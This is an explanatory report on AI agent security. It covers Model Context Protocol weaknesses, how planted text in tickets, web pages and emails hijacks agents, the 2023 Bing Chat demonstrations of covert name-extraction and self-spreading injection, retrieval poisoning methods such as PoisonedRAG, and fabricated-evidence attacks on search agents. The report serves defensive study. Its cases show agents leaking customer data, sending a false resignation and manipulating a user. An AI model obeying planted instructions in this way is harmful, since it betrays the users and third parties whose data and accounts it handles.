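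Ana would still have to judge the client's name, which can be misleading. Under the July revision, the preferred system is for each client to identify itself with a document on its developer's website. This proves that the developer controls the site. But a desktop program usually receives its authorization code at an address on the user's own computer, and the document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on Ana's computer could present a well-known assistant's document and collect the code.

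The proxy can distinguish Ana's assistant from `free-planner` because they are different clients. That check doesn't help when an agent obeys a planted instruction. The request then comes from a genuine client, with a valid token and access the user approved, so a server that follows every OAuth rule will carry it out.

### Why a handle must not work as a key

The July revision replaced sessions with handles, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket. The model reads a handle in one tool result and copies it into later calls. According to the specification, a handle should be "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing it should not give anyone permission to use the basket.

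Handles are easy to obtain. The model may copy them from its context window into a message or a call to another server, and they may end up in logs. Sequential numbers are worse, since a customer with basket 1042 can guess that 1041 exists. If the shop's server lets anyone who supplies a handle use the basket, an attacker can change a stranger's order without stealing a token.

The remedy is to store each basket under both the handle and the user's identity, taken from the verified access token. A request for Ana's basket with Ben's token then fails, even if Ben has the right handle. Servers without a login can't do this, so the handle alone has to control access. The Model Context Protocol guidance for such servers is to generate long random handles and let them expire.

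Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argued that this part of the revision makes a new attack possible, in which an instruction planted in a support ticket causes an agent to reveal a handle that the attacker can then use. The old session IDs travelled in the connection, where the model didn't see them, so Kale is right that the new design exposes more. But a leaked handle works as a credential only on a server that skips the ownership check or has no login. The ownership check also doesn't stop a simpler attack. If the planted instruction tells Ana's own agent to empty her basket, the request arrives with Ana's token and Ana's handle, so it passes the check.

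### Tool annotations

A host can limit approval requests to risky tools only if it can identify them. Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no *annotations* to each tool.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip confirmation if the answer is yes |
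| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with the outside world? | Yes | Check the result for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, so a host that follows them treats a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. Many servers ship without annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

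Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, because the server's developer writes them. A malicious server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. The maintainers knew this when they designed the feature, and a Model Context Protocol post recounts their debate. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the maintainers called all annotations hints, required clients to distrust them by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

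The objection is strongest for hints that make a host less cautious. A host that believes a false `readOnlyHint` skips a confirmation that might have stopped an attack, whereas believing a server that labels its tool destructive leads at most to an unnecessary question. A host can therefore act on warnings from any server, but accept claims that a tool is safe only from servers it has other reasons to trust, such as those its own company runs.

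Even an accurate annotation can mislead. A developer can correctly mark a tool that fetches web pages as read-only, because it changes nothing. But the address it requests can leak private data to the site's owner, and the page it returns can contain instructions to the agent. The danger of an email search tool also depends on which other tools the agent has. Annotations describe one tool at a time, and the maintainers point out that users routinely combine several servers in one session.

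Hosts have made little use of annotations beyond deciding when to ask for confirmation. According to the same post, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature in use was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on. This suggests that an optional restriction will protect only a minority. It doesn't show how much the other users valued safety, since many presumably needed an agent that could write, and people often leave settings alone.

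The maintainers were considering five proposals for further annotations, including one by GitHub and OpenAI to label trust and sensitivity. A working group was also discussing whether to label individual results. Labels on results would work better for the kettle reviews, because the same tool can return a shop's own text on one call and a stranger's on the next. The maintainers advise against relying on any such label where a user needs a guarantee, and recommend network controls or a sandbox instead.

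### Ordinary software flaws

Many of the weaknesses at these boundaries are conventional security flaws, unrelated to how language models read text. CoSAI's catalogue classes 19 of its numbered threats as conventional, eight as known threats that take a new form in MCP, and seven as specific to MCP. Its examples include a May 2025 flaw in Asana's AI features that mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organizations.

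#### Servers open to anyone

In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, counted 12,520 MCP services on April 28, 2026 that would list their tools for anyone who asked. They ran on 8,758 IP addresses. The count had passed 21,000 by May 6, but much of the rise probably reflects the scan reaching more of the internet, since Censys had started collecting data only on April 24.

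Censys classed 1,056 services as giving direct access to databases and 687 as controlling a computer, and about 90 offered a tool with a name such as `run_command`. Censys read the servers' tool lists but did not run any tools, so it could not tell how many worked. Some servers were probably tests, some may have required a password at a later step, and one that appeared to offer a company's production secrets was most likely a decoy meant to attract attackers. The count is good evidence that people put MCP servers online without a login, but weaker evidence of how much valuable data those servers expose.

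Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small, ordinary web host and found scans for MCP servers among the routine traffic.

#### The command that starts a local server

A host usually connects to a local server by starting it as a program on the same machine and exchanging text with it through standard input and output (STDIO). The host's settings contain the command that starts the server, so anyone who can change those settings can make the host run a command of their choice.

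OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described several ways for outsiders to do this. Some AI frameworks had web pages where a visitor could enter a server's command, sometimes without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, a planted instruction could lead the model to edit the settings, and the editor then ran the new command without a click from the user. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and got a harmless test entry into 9 of the 11 MCP server directories it tried. It counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

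OX Security asked Anthropic to change the protocol or its official software kits. OX Security says Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", and said that developers are responsible for checking what goes into the command. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position. According to the policy, a malicious local server can already do anything because the user has run it, and STDIO "is not a sandbox". bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that LangChain and Microsoft also defended the behaviour as intended.

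The maintainers are right that a feature for starting programs has to be able to start them. Their reply is less convincing on how to prevent misuse, because so many separate products made the same mistake. OX Security proposed that the official kits permit only commands from an approved list. That would stop the crudest attacks, but OX's own report describes a flaw that let attackers bypass such a list by passing dangerous arguments to an approved program. Isolating local servers from the rest of the machine would protect users better, whoever writes the command. For hosts that install a server with one click, the current guidance requires a prompt that shows the whole command and warns that it will run code on the user's computer. The prompt can help users who read it, but it doesn't protect products that let strangers enter commands through a web form.

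MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test servers, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-49596. (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.) The NSA reports that the program accepted unverified messages, so attackers could run code on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

#### Requests to places the attacker cannot reach

Many MCP servers fetch an address that the agent supplies. A server inside a company's network can often reach systems that outsiders can't, such as an internal administration page. If the server doesn't check where an address leads, an attacker who influences the agent can make the server fetch that page and return its content. This attack is called *server-side request forgery*.

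*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five organizations that fixed the problem after reports from one independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin. In Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a crafted input could redirect the server's requests to internal addresses (CVE-2026-14540, severity 8.0 out of 10). JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools for fetching content; one checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched anything. The other three organizations were the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. They support his prediction, but he chose which servers to examine, so they don't show how common the flaw is.

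Checking the address as written is not enough, because a harmless-looking name can lead to an internal machine and a permitted site can redirect the request elsewhere. Google's fix restricts which IP addresses the server may contact and guards against names that switch to a different address between the check and the request. Hosts face the same danger during an OAuth login, when they follow addresses that the MCP server gives them. A malicious server can point these at the host's internal network.

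### The NSA's criticisms and the July revision

The NSA argued in its guidance that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. The guidance addressed the November 2025 version, so some of its criticisms are out of date. The table compares its main criticisms with the July 2026 version.

| NSA criticism | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The protocol does not tie a session to an identity | Partly answered: the protocol has no sessions, and servers that use authorization must check a token on every request |
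| Authorization is optional | Unchanged |
| Client and server cannot exchange role-based permissions | Largely unchanged: scopes limit operations, but no standard set of roles exists |
| The protocol leaves token expiry, renewal and revocation to others | Partly answered: authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens and must regularly replace the long-lived tokens that desktop programs use to renew them |
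| An approved server can change what it does without new approval | Unanswered: a client can subscribe to notices of a changed tool list, but need not ask the user again |
| Messages carry no signatures or protection against replay | Unanswered |
| Audit logs are thin or missing | Largely unanswered: the revision deprecated the protocol's own logging, which still works for at least a year, though tool names in HTTP headers make calls easier to record |
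| Clients can share information freely among servers | Unchanged |

The revision addressed the criticisms about identity most fully. It removed session IDs, so an attacker can't hijack a session, although a server that grants access to anyone holding one of its handles brings the risk back. The checks on issuers go beyond what the NSA asked for. Model Context Protocol also now requires clients to keep credentials from different authorization servers separate.

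Keeping authorization optional is defensible for a public weather service or a program on the user's own computer, but hard to defend for a server that holds private data. Judging by Censys's count, some operators of such servers appear to leave it off too. The missing rule on renewed approval probably matters more to ordinary users. A person approves a server once, based on the tools it offers at the time, and its developer can rewrite those tools later. Notifying the client of the change does little good if the client simply loads the new descriptions into the model's context.

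Some of the NSA's advice addresses problems that the protocol can't solve. The agency tells organizations to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when they have vetted the tool, and to keep tools that handle public data separate from those that handle sensitive records. For private data, it recommends running the MCP server locally and filtering outgoing traffic to allow only known destinations.

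## How can text that a model reads change what it does?

A model can follow an instruction planted in an email or web page because it computes each token of its output from everything in its context window, regardless of who wrote the text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term *prompt injection* in 2022, describes the contents of the window as "glued together".

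Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, and the same token starts with the same vector wherever it appears. The word "send" therefore looks identical at this stage in the developer's rules and in a stranger's email. The model then updates each token's vector, layer by layer, using a weighted sum over the tokens so far. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum by source:

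update = Σ α_j v_j (trusted tokens) + Σ α_j v_j (untrusted tokens)

Here v_j is a vector computed from the token at position j, and α_j is the weight the model gives that token. Both sums feed the same vector, which the model uses to determine whether to write a sentence or call a tool. The design does not force the weights on untrusted tokens to zero, and if they were zero, the model could not summarize an email.

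### Role markers are learned cues

Special tokens in the sequence label where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool result begins and ends, and developers train models to give tool results less authority than user messages. But these labels only shift the probabilities of later tokens and do not block anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore describes role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

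Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers affect a model internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its answers. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which marker surrounded a passage from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

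Next, the researchers took messages that real users had written to chatbots and wrapped them in tool markers. Across four models, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role no more than 20%. The models' internal activity depended more on how the text sounded than on its label. System text also registered less as system text the further into the sequence it came, and adding more system markers made no difference.

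The measurement also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarized a web page containing a planted command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same, but the wording around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials where the command scored lowest as user text and in 70% of those where it scored highest. The wording may have affected whether the agent obeyed in other ways, so this does not prove that confusion about roles explains every success. The classifier tests covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

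Markers can also be wrong from the start. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a set of tests for indirect prompt injection, examined OpenClaw, an agent that people can add to group chats. OpenClaw labelled tool output as tool results, but it gave messages from everyone in a group the same user label as its owner's messages. Even a model that followed the labels perfectly could not have told the owner from a stranger. All the group-chat attacks in the tests succeeded.

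### The agent loop in symbols

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. At step t, counting from 0, the loop runs

x_t = Γ(C_t),  u_t = Π(x_t),  d_t = P(C_t, u_t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_t | The context at step t, made up of the four parts below |
| C_sys-dev | Rules from the system prompt and the developer |
| C_user | The authorized user's request |
| C_agent,t | The agent's own messages and proposed actions so far |
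| C_env,t | Everything that has come in from outside, such as emails, web pages and tool results |
| Γ (gamma) | Prompt construction: the software that turns the context into the model's input |
| x_t | That input, a single sequence of tokens |
| Π (pi) | The policy: the model, together with the rule for picking its output |
| u_t | What the model proposes, either a reply or a tool call |
| P | The execution gate: software that checks a proposed tool call before it runs |
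| d_t | The gate's decision: allow, send to a person for review, or block |

If the gate allows a tool call, the tool runs and returns a result, o_t. The software adds u_t to C_agent and o_t to C_env to form the next context, C_(t+1), and the loop repeats.

C_t holds the user's request and a stranger's email in separate parts, so ordinary software could keep them apart. Γ then puts both into x_t, where only role markers distinguish them. The gate runs outside the model, so it can apply a fixed rule whatever the model has read, provided that someone has written a suitable rule.

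### One planted paragraph in a support ticket

Suppose Maya works in customer support and asks an assistant to summarize the morning's tickets and send each customer a short reply. The assistant can read tickets, look up customer records and send replies. In one ticket, a man Maya has never dealt with complains about a late parcel. He also includes a paragraph addressed to the assistant, which describes looking up another customer, Nora, as a routine part of handling his complaint. He asks the assistant to include her address and phone number in its reply.

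| Step | New in the context | What the model proposes | Why the gate allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | The company's rules, the tool descriptions and Maya's request | Read the morning's tickets | Maya asked about them |
| t = 1 | The text of the tickets, including the planted paragraph | Look up Nora's record | The assistant has permission to look up customers |
| t = 2 | The lookup and Nora's record | Reply to the man with Nora's address and phone number | The assistant has permission to send replies |
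| t = 3 onward | The reply and confirmation that it went out | Reply to the other customers, then give Maya a summary | These are the actions Maya requested |

Authority is confused at t = 1. The planted paragraph is in C_env, so it should count only as evidence of what one customer wants, but the model acts as if it were in C_user. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express this kind of failure with a formula. In simplified form it is

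LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

I stands for the instructions, D for the data and A for the attacker's text. The formula means that the model produces nearly the same output with A inside the data as it would with A among its instructions. Here, the assistant behaves as if Maya herself had asked it to send Nora's details to the man. (Choi and colleagues' main subject is a different attack, in which false data misleads a model without giving it any instruction.)

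The assistant can't ignore every request in a ticket, because honest tickets are mostly requests. If the man had asked for a copy of his own invoice, Maya would probably have wanted the assistant to send it. He is allowed to ask about his own order but not about Nora, and the company's systems would block him if he tried to open her record himself. The assistant's login can open it because Maya's job requires access to every customer's record. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, like the calendar proxy that gave an attacker access to Ana's calendar.

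By t = 2, the attack no longer depends on one sentence, because the context now also contains the model's own lookup and Nora's record. Together with the planted paragraph, they make sending the reply look like finishing a job already under way. Deleting the ticket would leave the lookup and the record in place. The man doesn't have to send anything more, because the loop keeps his instruction in the context. Maya's summary may mention only a late parcel.

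The example is invented, but an attack could realistically take this route. Willison describes how the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on the code editor Cursor using MCP and the ticket systems Jira and Zendesk.

### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and built the first examples. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake's team tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock applications they built on OpenAI's models.

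Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser, so researchers hid instructions in a page's code, where a reader would not see them. In one test, the hidden text told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The user, playing a journalist, asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked about the user's work, and then asked whether the user wrote under a real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to an exclusive website, whose address ended in a code based on the name. The researchers had supplied only the goal, and the model came up with the small talk and the offer of an exclusive website. If the user didn't give a name at first, the chatbot could ask again later.

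Bing Chat had a filter that ended the session when a user typed a known type of forbidden prompt, but the filter did not block the same kind of prompt when it came from a web page.

The mock applications showed how an attack could spread and persist. An email assistant read a message containing planted instructions and forwarded them to the contacts in its address book, as a computer worm would. Another assistant saved part of its planted instructions in long-term memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, when it began following the instructions again.

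Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. The pages they had Bing read were local files, and their mock applications returned prepared content. The attack on Copilot became much less effective when they placed it in a larger program. The models they used are long obsolete, but current agents use the same loop with far more tools.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

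Willison named prompt injection after *SQL injection*, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a program finds a customer's tickets by pasting the customer's name into a command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command. Here that only causes an error, but an attacker can write text after the apostrophe that forms a valid command, such as one that returns every customer's tickets.

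The cure is a *parameterized query*, in which the program sends the command and the name separately:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the name. It then treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains, so the programmer doesn't have to anticipate every attack.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Its technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, made the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference, but a model uses all its input to predict the next token. Training a model to prefer its real instructions, or highlighting which text is data, adds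 a distinction that the underlying system doesn't have. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

Databases and models also differ in how they process the marks that separate one piece of text from the next. Choi and colleagues point out that an attack on a database has to use exactly the right mark, because the database follows strict rules. Programmers can therefore make a mark harmless by altering it slightly. But a model interprets marks by probability, so it may accept an altered one as real.

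David C recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers should make attacks less likely and limit what a successful one can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. SQL injection is a cautionary example, because attackers knew of it in the 1990s but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most had adopted the fix.

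### No guarantee, but no fixed rate either

The NCSC argues convincingly that no setting makes a model treat a passage purely as data, so a developer can't rule out in advance that some wording will work. Models may still be able to tell instructions from data to some extent. A system that only predicts the next token can predict differently after a tool marker than after a user marker, and training strengthens that difference. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, simple planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against five of six models, and in 26% against the sixth.

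Pant and colleagues tried to turn the argument into a theorem. They begin with the problem of telling trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal vectors. If each kind is equally common, even the best possible classifier makes errors at the rate

error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable, but the minimum error rate is only 1% at a TV of 0.98 and 0.01% at 0.9998. Calculating this minimum requires measuring TV, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the vectors deep inside a model overlap.

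In the other half of their proof, Pant and colleagues point out that someone can phrase, translate or encode the same request in endlessly many ways, while training covers a finite number. Good behaviour on the wordings in training therefore can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. That is correct, but it doesn't support their stronger conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

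The property the paper analyses also differs from resistance to prompt injection. It requires a model to make the same decisions about tools and refusals whenever two texts mean the same thing, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however phrased, would satisfy it. In the paper's experiment, two small models refused all five attacks, although the planted text changed the wording of their answers.

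The success rate of attacks therefore has to be measured, and even a low rate can be dangerous because attackers can try many times. Those who can see the results can also improve their wording with each attempt. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that software can automate the search for wording that works whenever the separation between instructions and data is only probabilistic. Repeated attempts also give defenders a chance to notice the attack, so David C advises logging failed tool calls.

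In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, OpenAI similarly says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company still expects training and other safeguards to keep reducing the risk.

The argument also applies to how developers build models and agents now. Pant and colleagues exclude three designs from their theorem: separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally prevents untrusted text from reaching certain computations, and outside software that decides which tools may run. These could provide guarantees that training can't. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even completely separating instructions from data wouldn't stop every attack, because harmful data can end up in the values an agent passes to its tools.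 If Maya's assistant sent refunds to whatever account number a ticket gave, a false number in the ticket would send the money to the wrong account.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a rule for recognizing when a planted instruction can lead to stolen data. An agent is at risk if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. Maya's assistant meets all three conditions because it can access customer records, reads tickets, and sends replies.

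To steal data through an AI agent in this way, an outsider needs the agent to have access to private data, untrusted content where the outsider can plant an instruction, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft even if the model obeys every instruction it reads, so a developer can apply this rule without knowing how often attacks succeed.

Removing any of the three parts completely is difficult. An assistant for support tickets has to read tickets, and untrusted content also includes tool descriptions from a server that the user has no reason to trust, since these can contain hidden instructions too. Ways for data to get out are easy to overlook. If Maya's company removed the reply tool, the assistant could still put Nora's phone number into the address of an image in its summary, and loading the image on Maya's screen would send the number to the attacker's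 website. According to Willison, companies have usually fixed reported attacks by closing the specific route the attacker used to get data out. They can do this for their own products, but not for every combination of MCP servers a user might put together, and a single server can supply all three parts.

An attack can also do harm without stealing data. Maya's assistant could delete records or give her a false summary even if it had no way to send anything out. Without access to private data, it could still send insulting replies in the company's name. OpenAI found an attack of this kind while testing the agent in its browser. An automated attacker placed an email in a test inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation.

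Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such actions. It broadens external communication to include changing things, and private data to include sensitive systems. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three properties in one session. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, but later added a correction. He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things can still do harm without access to private data or sensitive systems, though the rule treats it as safe. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public help page could follow a planted instruction to replace the company's phone number with a scammer's.

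## Can outside data mislead a model without giving it instructions?

If a scammer's phone number gets onto a company's help page, an assistant may give that number to a customer who asks how to reach the company. The assistant is repeating what it found on the page it is supposed to use, not following a planted instruction, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would make the same mistake.

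*Retrieval poisoning* means planting false or slanted content where a model's search will find it, so that the answer changes.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage P must meet:

retrieval: P ∈ top-k(Q; D ∪ Γ)

generation: model(Q; P) = R

Here Q is the question, D is the honest collection, Γ is the set of planted passages and R is the answer the attacker wants. The first condition requires P to be among the k passages that best match Q. The second requires the model to answer R when it reads P.

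The *Magic Flute* example shows why an attacker needs both. The question about the year of the premiere is at (1, 0), and the accurate passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer 1801 instead of 1791, and the software keeps only the highest-scoring passage.

| Planted text | Vector | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated | (1, 0) | 1 | Ranks first but offers no answer |
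| A false account of the premiere | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | Could mislead the model, but the honest passage outranks it |
| The question, then the false account | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | Ranks first and supplies 1801 |

If the software kept two passages, the false one would reach the model even without the question at its start, but the model would also read the accurate passage and have to choose between two dates.

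Zou and colleagues used the combination in the last row. For each question, they had GPT-4 write a false passage of about 30 words. If a model that read only the passage did not give the intended answer, GPT-4 tried again. On average, one to three tries were enough. They then put the question in front of the passage. This version of the attack needs no access to the search software or to the model that answers.

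The researchers planted five passages for each of 300 questions, in three collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The software retrieved five passages per question. Across eight models of the time, including GPT-4, the attacker's answer appeared for 88% to 99% of the questions. On the smallest collection, the researchers also tried texts that met only one condition. The software always retrieved a bare copy of the question, but this produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Text optimized only to control the model's output never reached the model, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time.

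The attack worked about as well on 21 million passages from Wikipedia. A large collection offers little protection, because a planted passage only has to outrank the few texts that best match the question.

The high success rates are less informative about how models weigh evidence. Zou and colleagues planted five passages and the software retrieved five, so the model read almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the top results. Zou and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this, since success fell once the software retrieved more than five passages.

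### How models weigh a document against what they learned

A planted passage may also have to overcome what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict. A document can contradict what the model learned, two documents can contradict each other, or the model's learned knowledge can be inconsistent, so that it gives different answers when someone rephrases a question.

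*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured the first kind with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. They gave each of six models a document containing the answer, then changed the answer in the document. When a model could answer correctly without the document, it still adopted the document's error between 31% (Claude Opus) and 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. Models adopted small errors more often than large ones, and were more likely to adopt an error when they were less confident in their own answer.

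One of their examples concerns the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which was wrong. After reading the true document, it gave the correct answer, 30 mg. When the researchers changed the figure in the document to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, and when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Ignoring documents altogether would have prevented the 45 mg error, but also the correction to 30 mg.

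*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When one false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. For the best-known third of the subjects, they fell to about 71%.

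The wording of the task mattered more. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%. DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time.

In the first test, the models almost always accepted the false sentence, but this probably overstates the danger from search results. The sentence was in the user's own message, and a model has good reason to go along with its user. The models also couldn't answer many of the questions on their own. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and Claude 52%.

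Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge can't be the general remedy, because people retrieve documents mainly to supply what the model doesn't know. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that always following the document and always relying on memory can both do harm. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Models may therefore resist correction on changing facts, for which they most need a current document.

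### One planted passage against recent models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) let the attacker supply only one of the five passages the model read, with a limit of 100 words. They used 100 questions from each of three standard sets and kept only those that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three sets.

| What the planted passage does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
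|---|---|---|
| Asserts the false answer | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Backs it with invented experts or institutions | 57–72% | 29–47% |
| Names the true answer and explains it away as a misconception | 62–77% | 31–44% |
| Presents the true answer as out of date | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Pushes the false answer in the style of an instruction | 91–99% | 53–57% |

GPT-5.5 resisted most of these passages better than GPT-5.2 did, but the false update remained very effective. Developers will find it hard to train models to resist false updates, because true ones have the same form. A model that distrusted every report of a changed figure would also reject accurate reports.

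The true rates are probably lower, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply rejected it. This would inflate the rates most for models that explain disagreements among their sources.

### Errors that nobody planted

In 2024, Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Wu and colleagues presume that the summaries drew on erroneous or satirical web pages. Outdated data can also mislead a model. A company's index may still hold last year's refund policy, which was correct when someone saved it.

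A poisoned page, an honest mistake and an outdated policy can all give the model a relevant passage with a wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Refreshing the index removes stale data, and showing the model each document's date helps it choose the newer of two. Honest mistakes often differ from source to source, so a second source may well contradict them, unless one copied the other. An attacker can put today's date on a page, write it to rank for one particular question and publish other pages that agree with it.

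Even true and current passages can mislead a model. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took test questions and wrote close variants with different answers. They then supplemented the search results for the original questions with documents that correctly answered the variants. In their example, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Best Picture award finds a document about the film the presenters first announced and gives that film as its answer.

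Zhang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. The added documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for search, which fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. Gemini 3 Flash did better on one set with the added documents, apparently because it used some of them as clues. Telling GPT-5 mini to work out exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced how often it gave the variant's answer, from 20.7% to 14.3%.

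The facts in these documents were right, so checking them would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues point out that sellers could exploit the weakness with accurate product pages that closely match a shopper's request but fail one of its requirements.

### Pages written to win recommendations

Businesses have long written web pages to rank well in search engines. *Generative engine optimization* applies the same practice to AI answers. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested what happens when the pages contain fabricated evidence.

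The researchers wrote 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Agents running on 13 models searched using a program that returned saved Google results, with one to three of the ten results replaced by pages promoting the attacker's chosen product. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that product.

| What the attacker planted | Average success rate | Highest for any model |
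|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an authoritative institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, while fabricated evidence often did. The overall success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 15% of the failed attacks in the last row, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim, even though it didn't recommend the product.

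A model can also have a low rate because it is too suspicious. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked models which add-on to install for the agent OpenClaw in ten situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, even with clean search results. GPT-5.4 mini answered well with clean results, but with three planted pages it recommended an invented add-on all ten times and supplied the command to install it.

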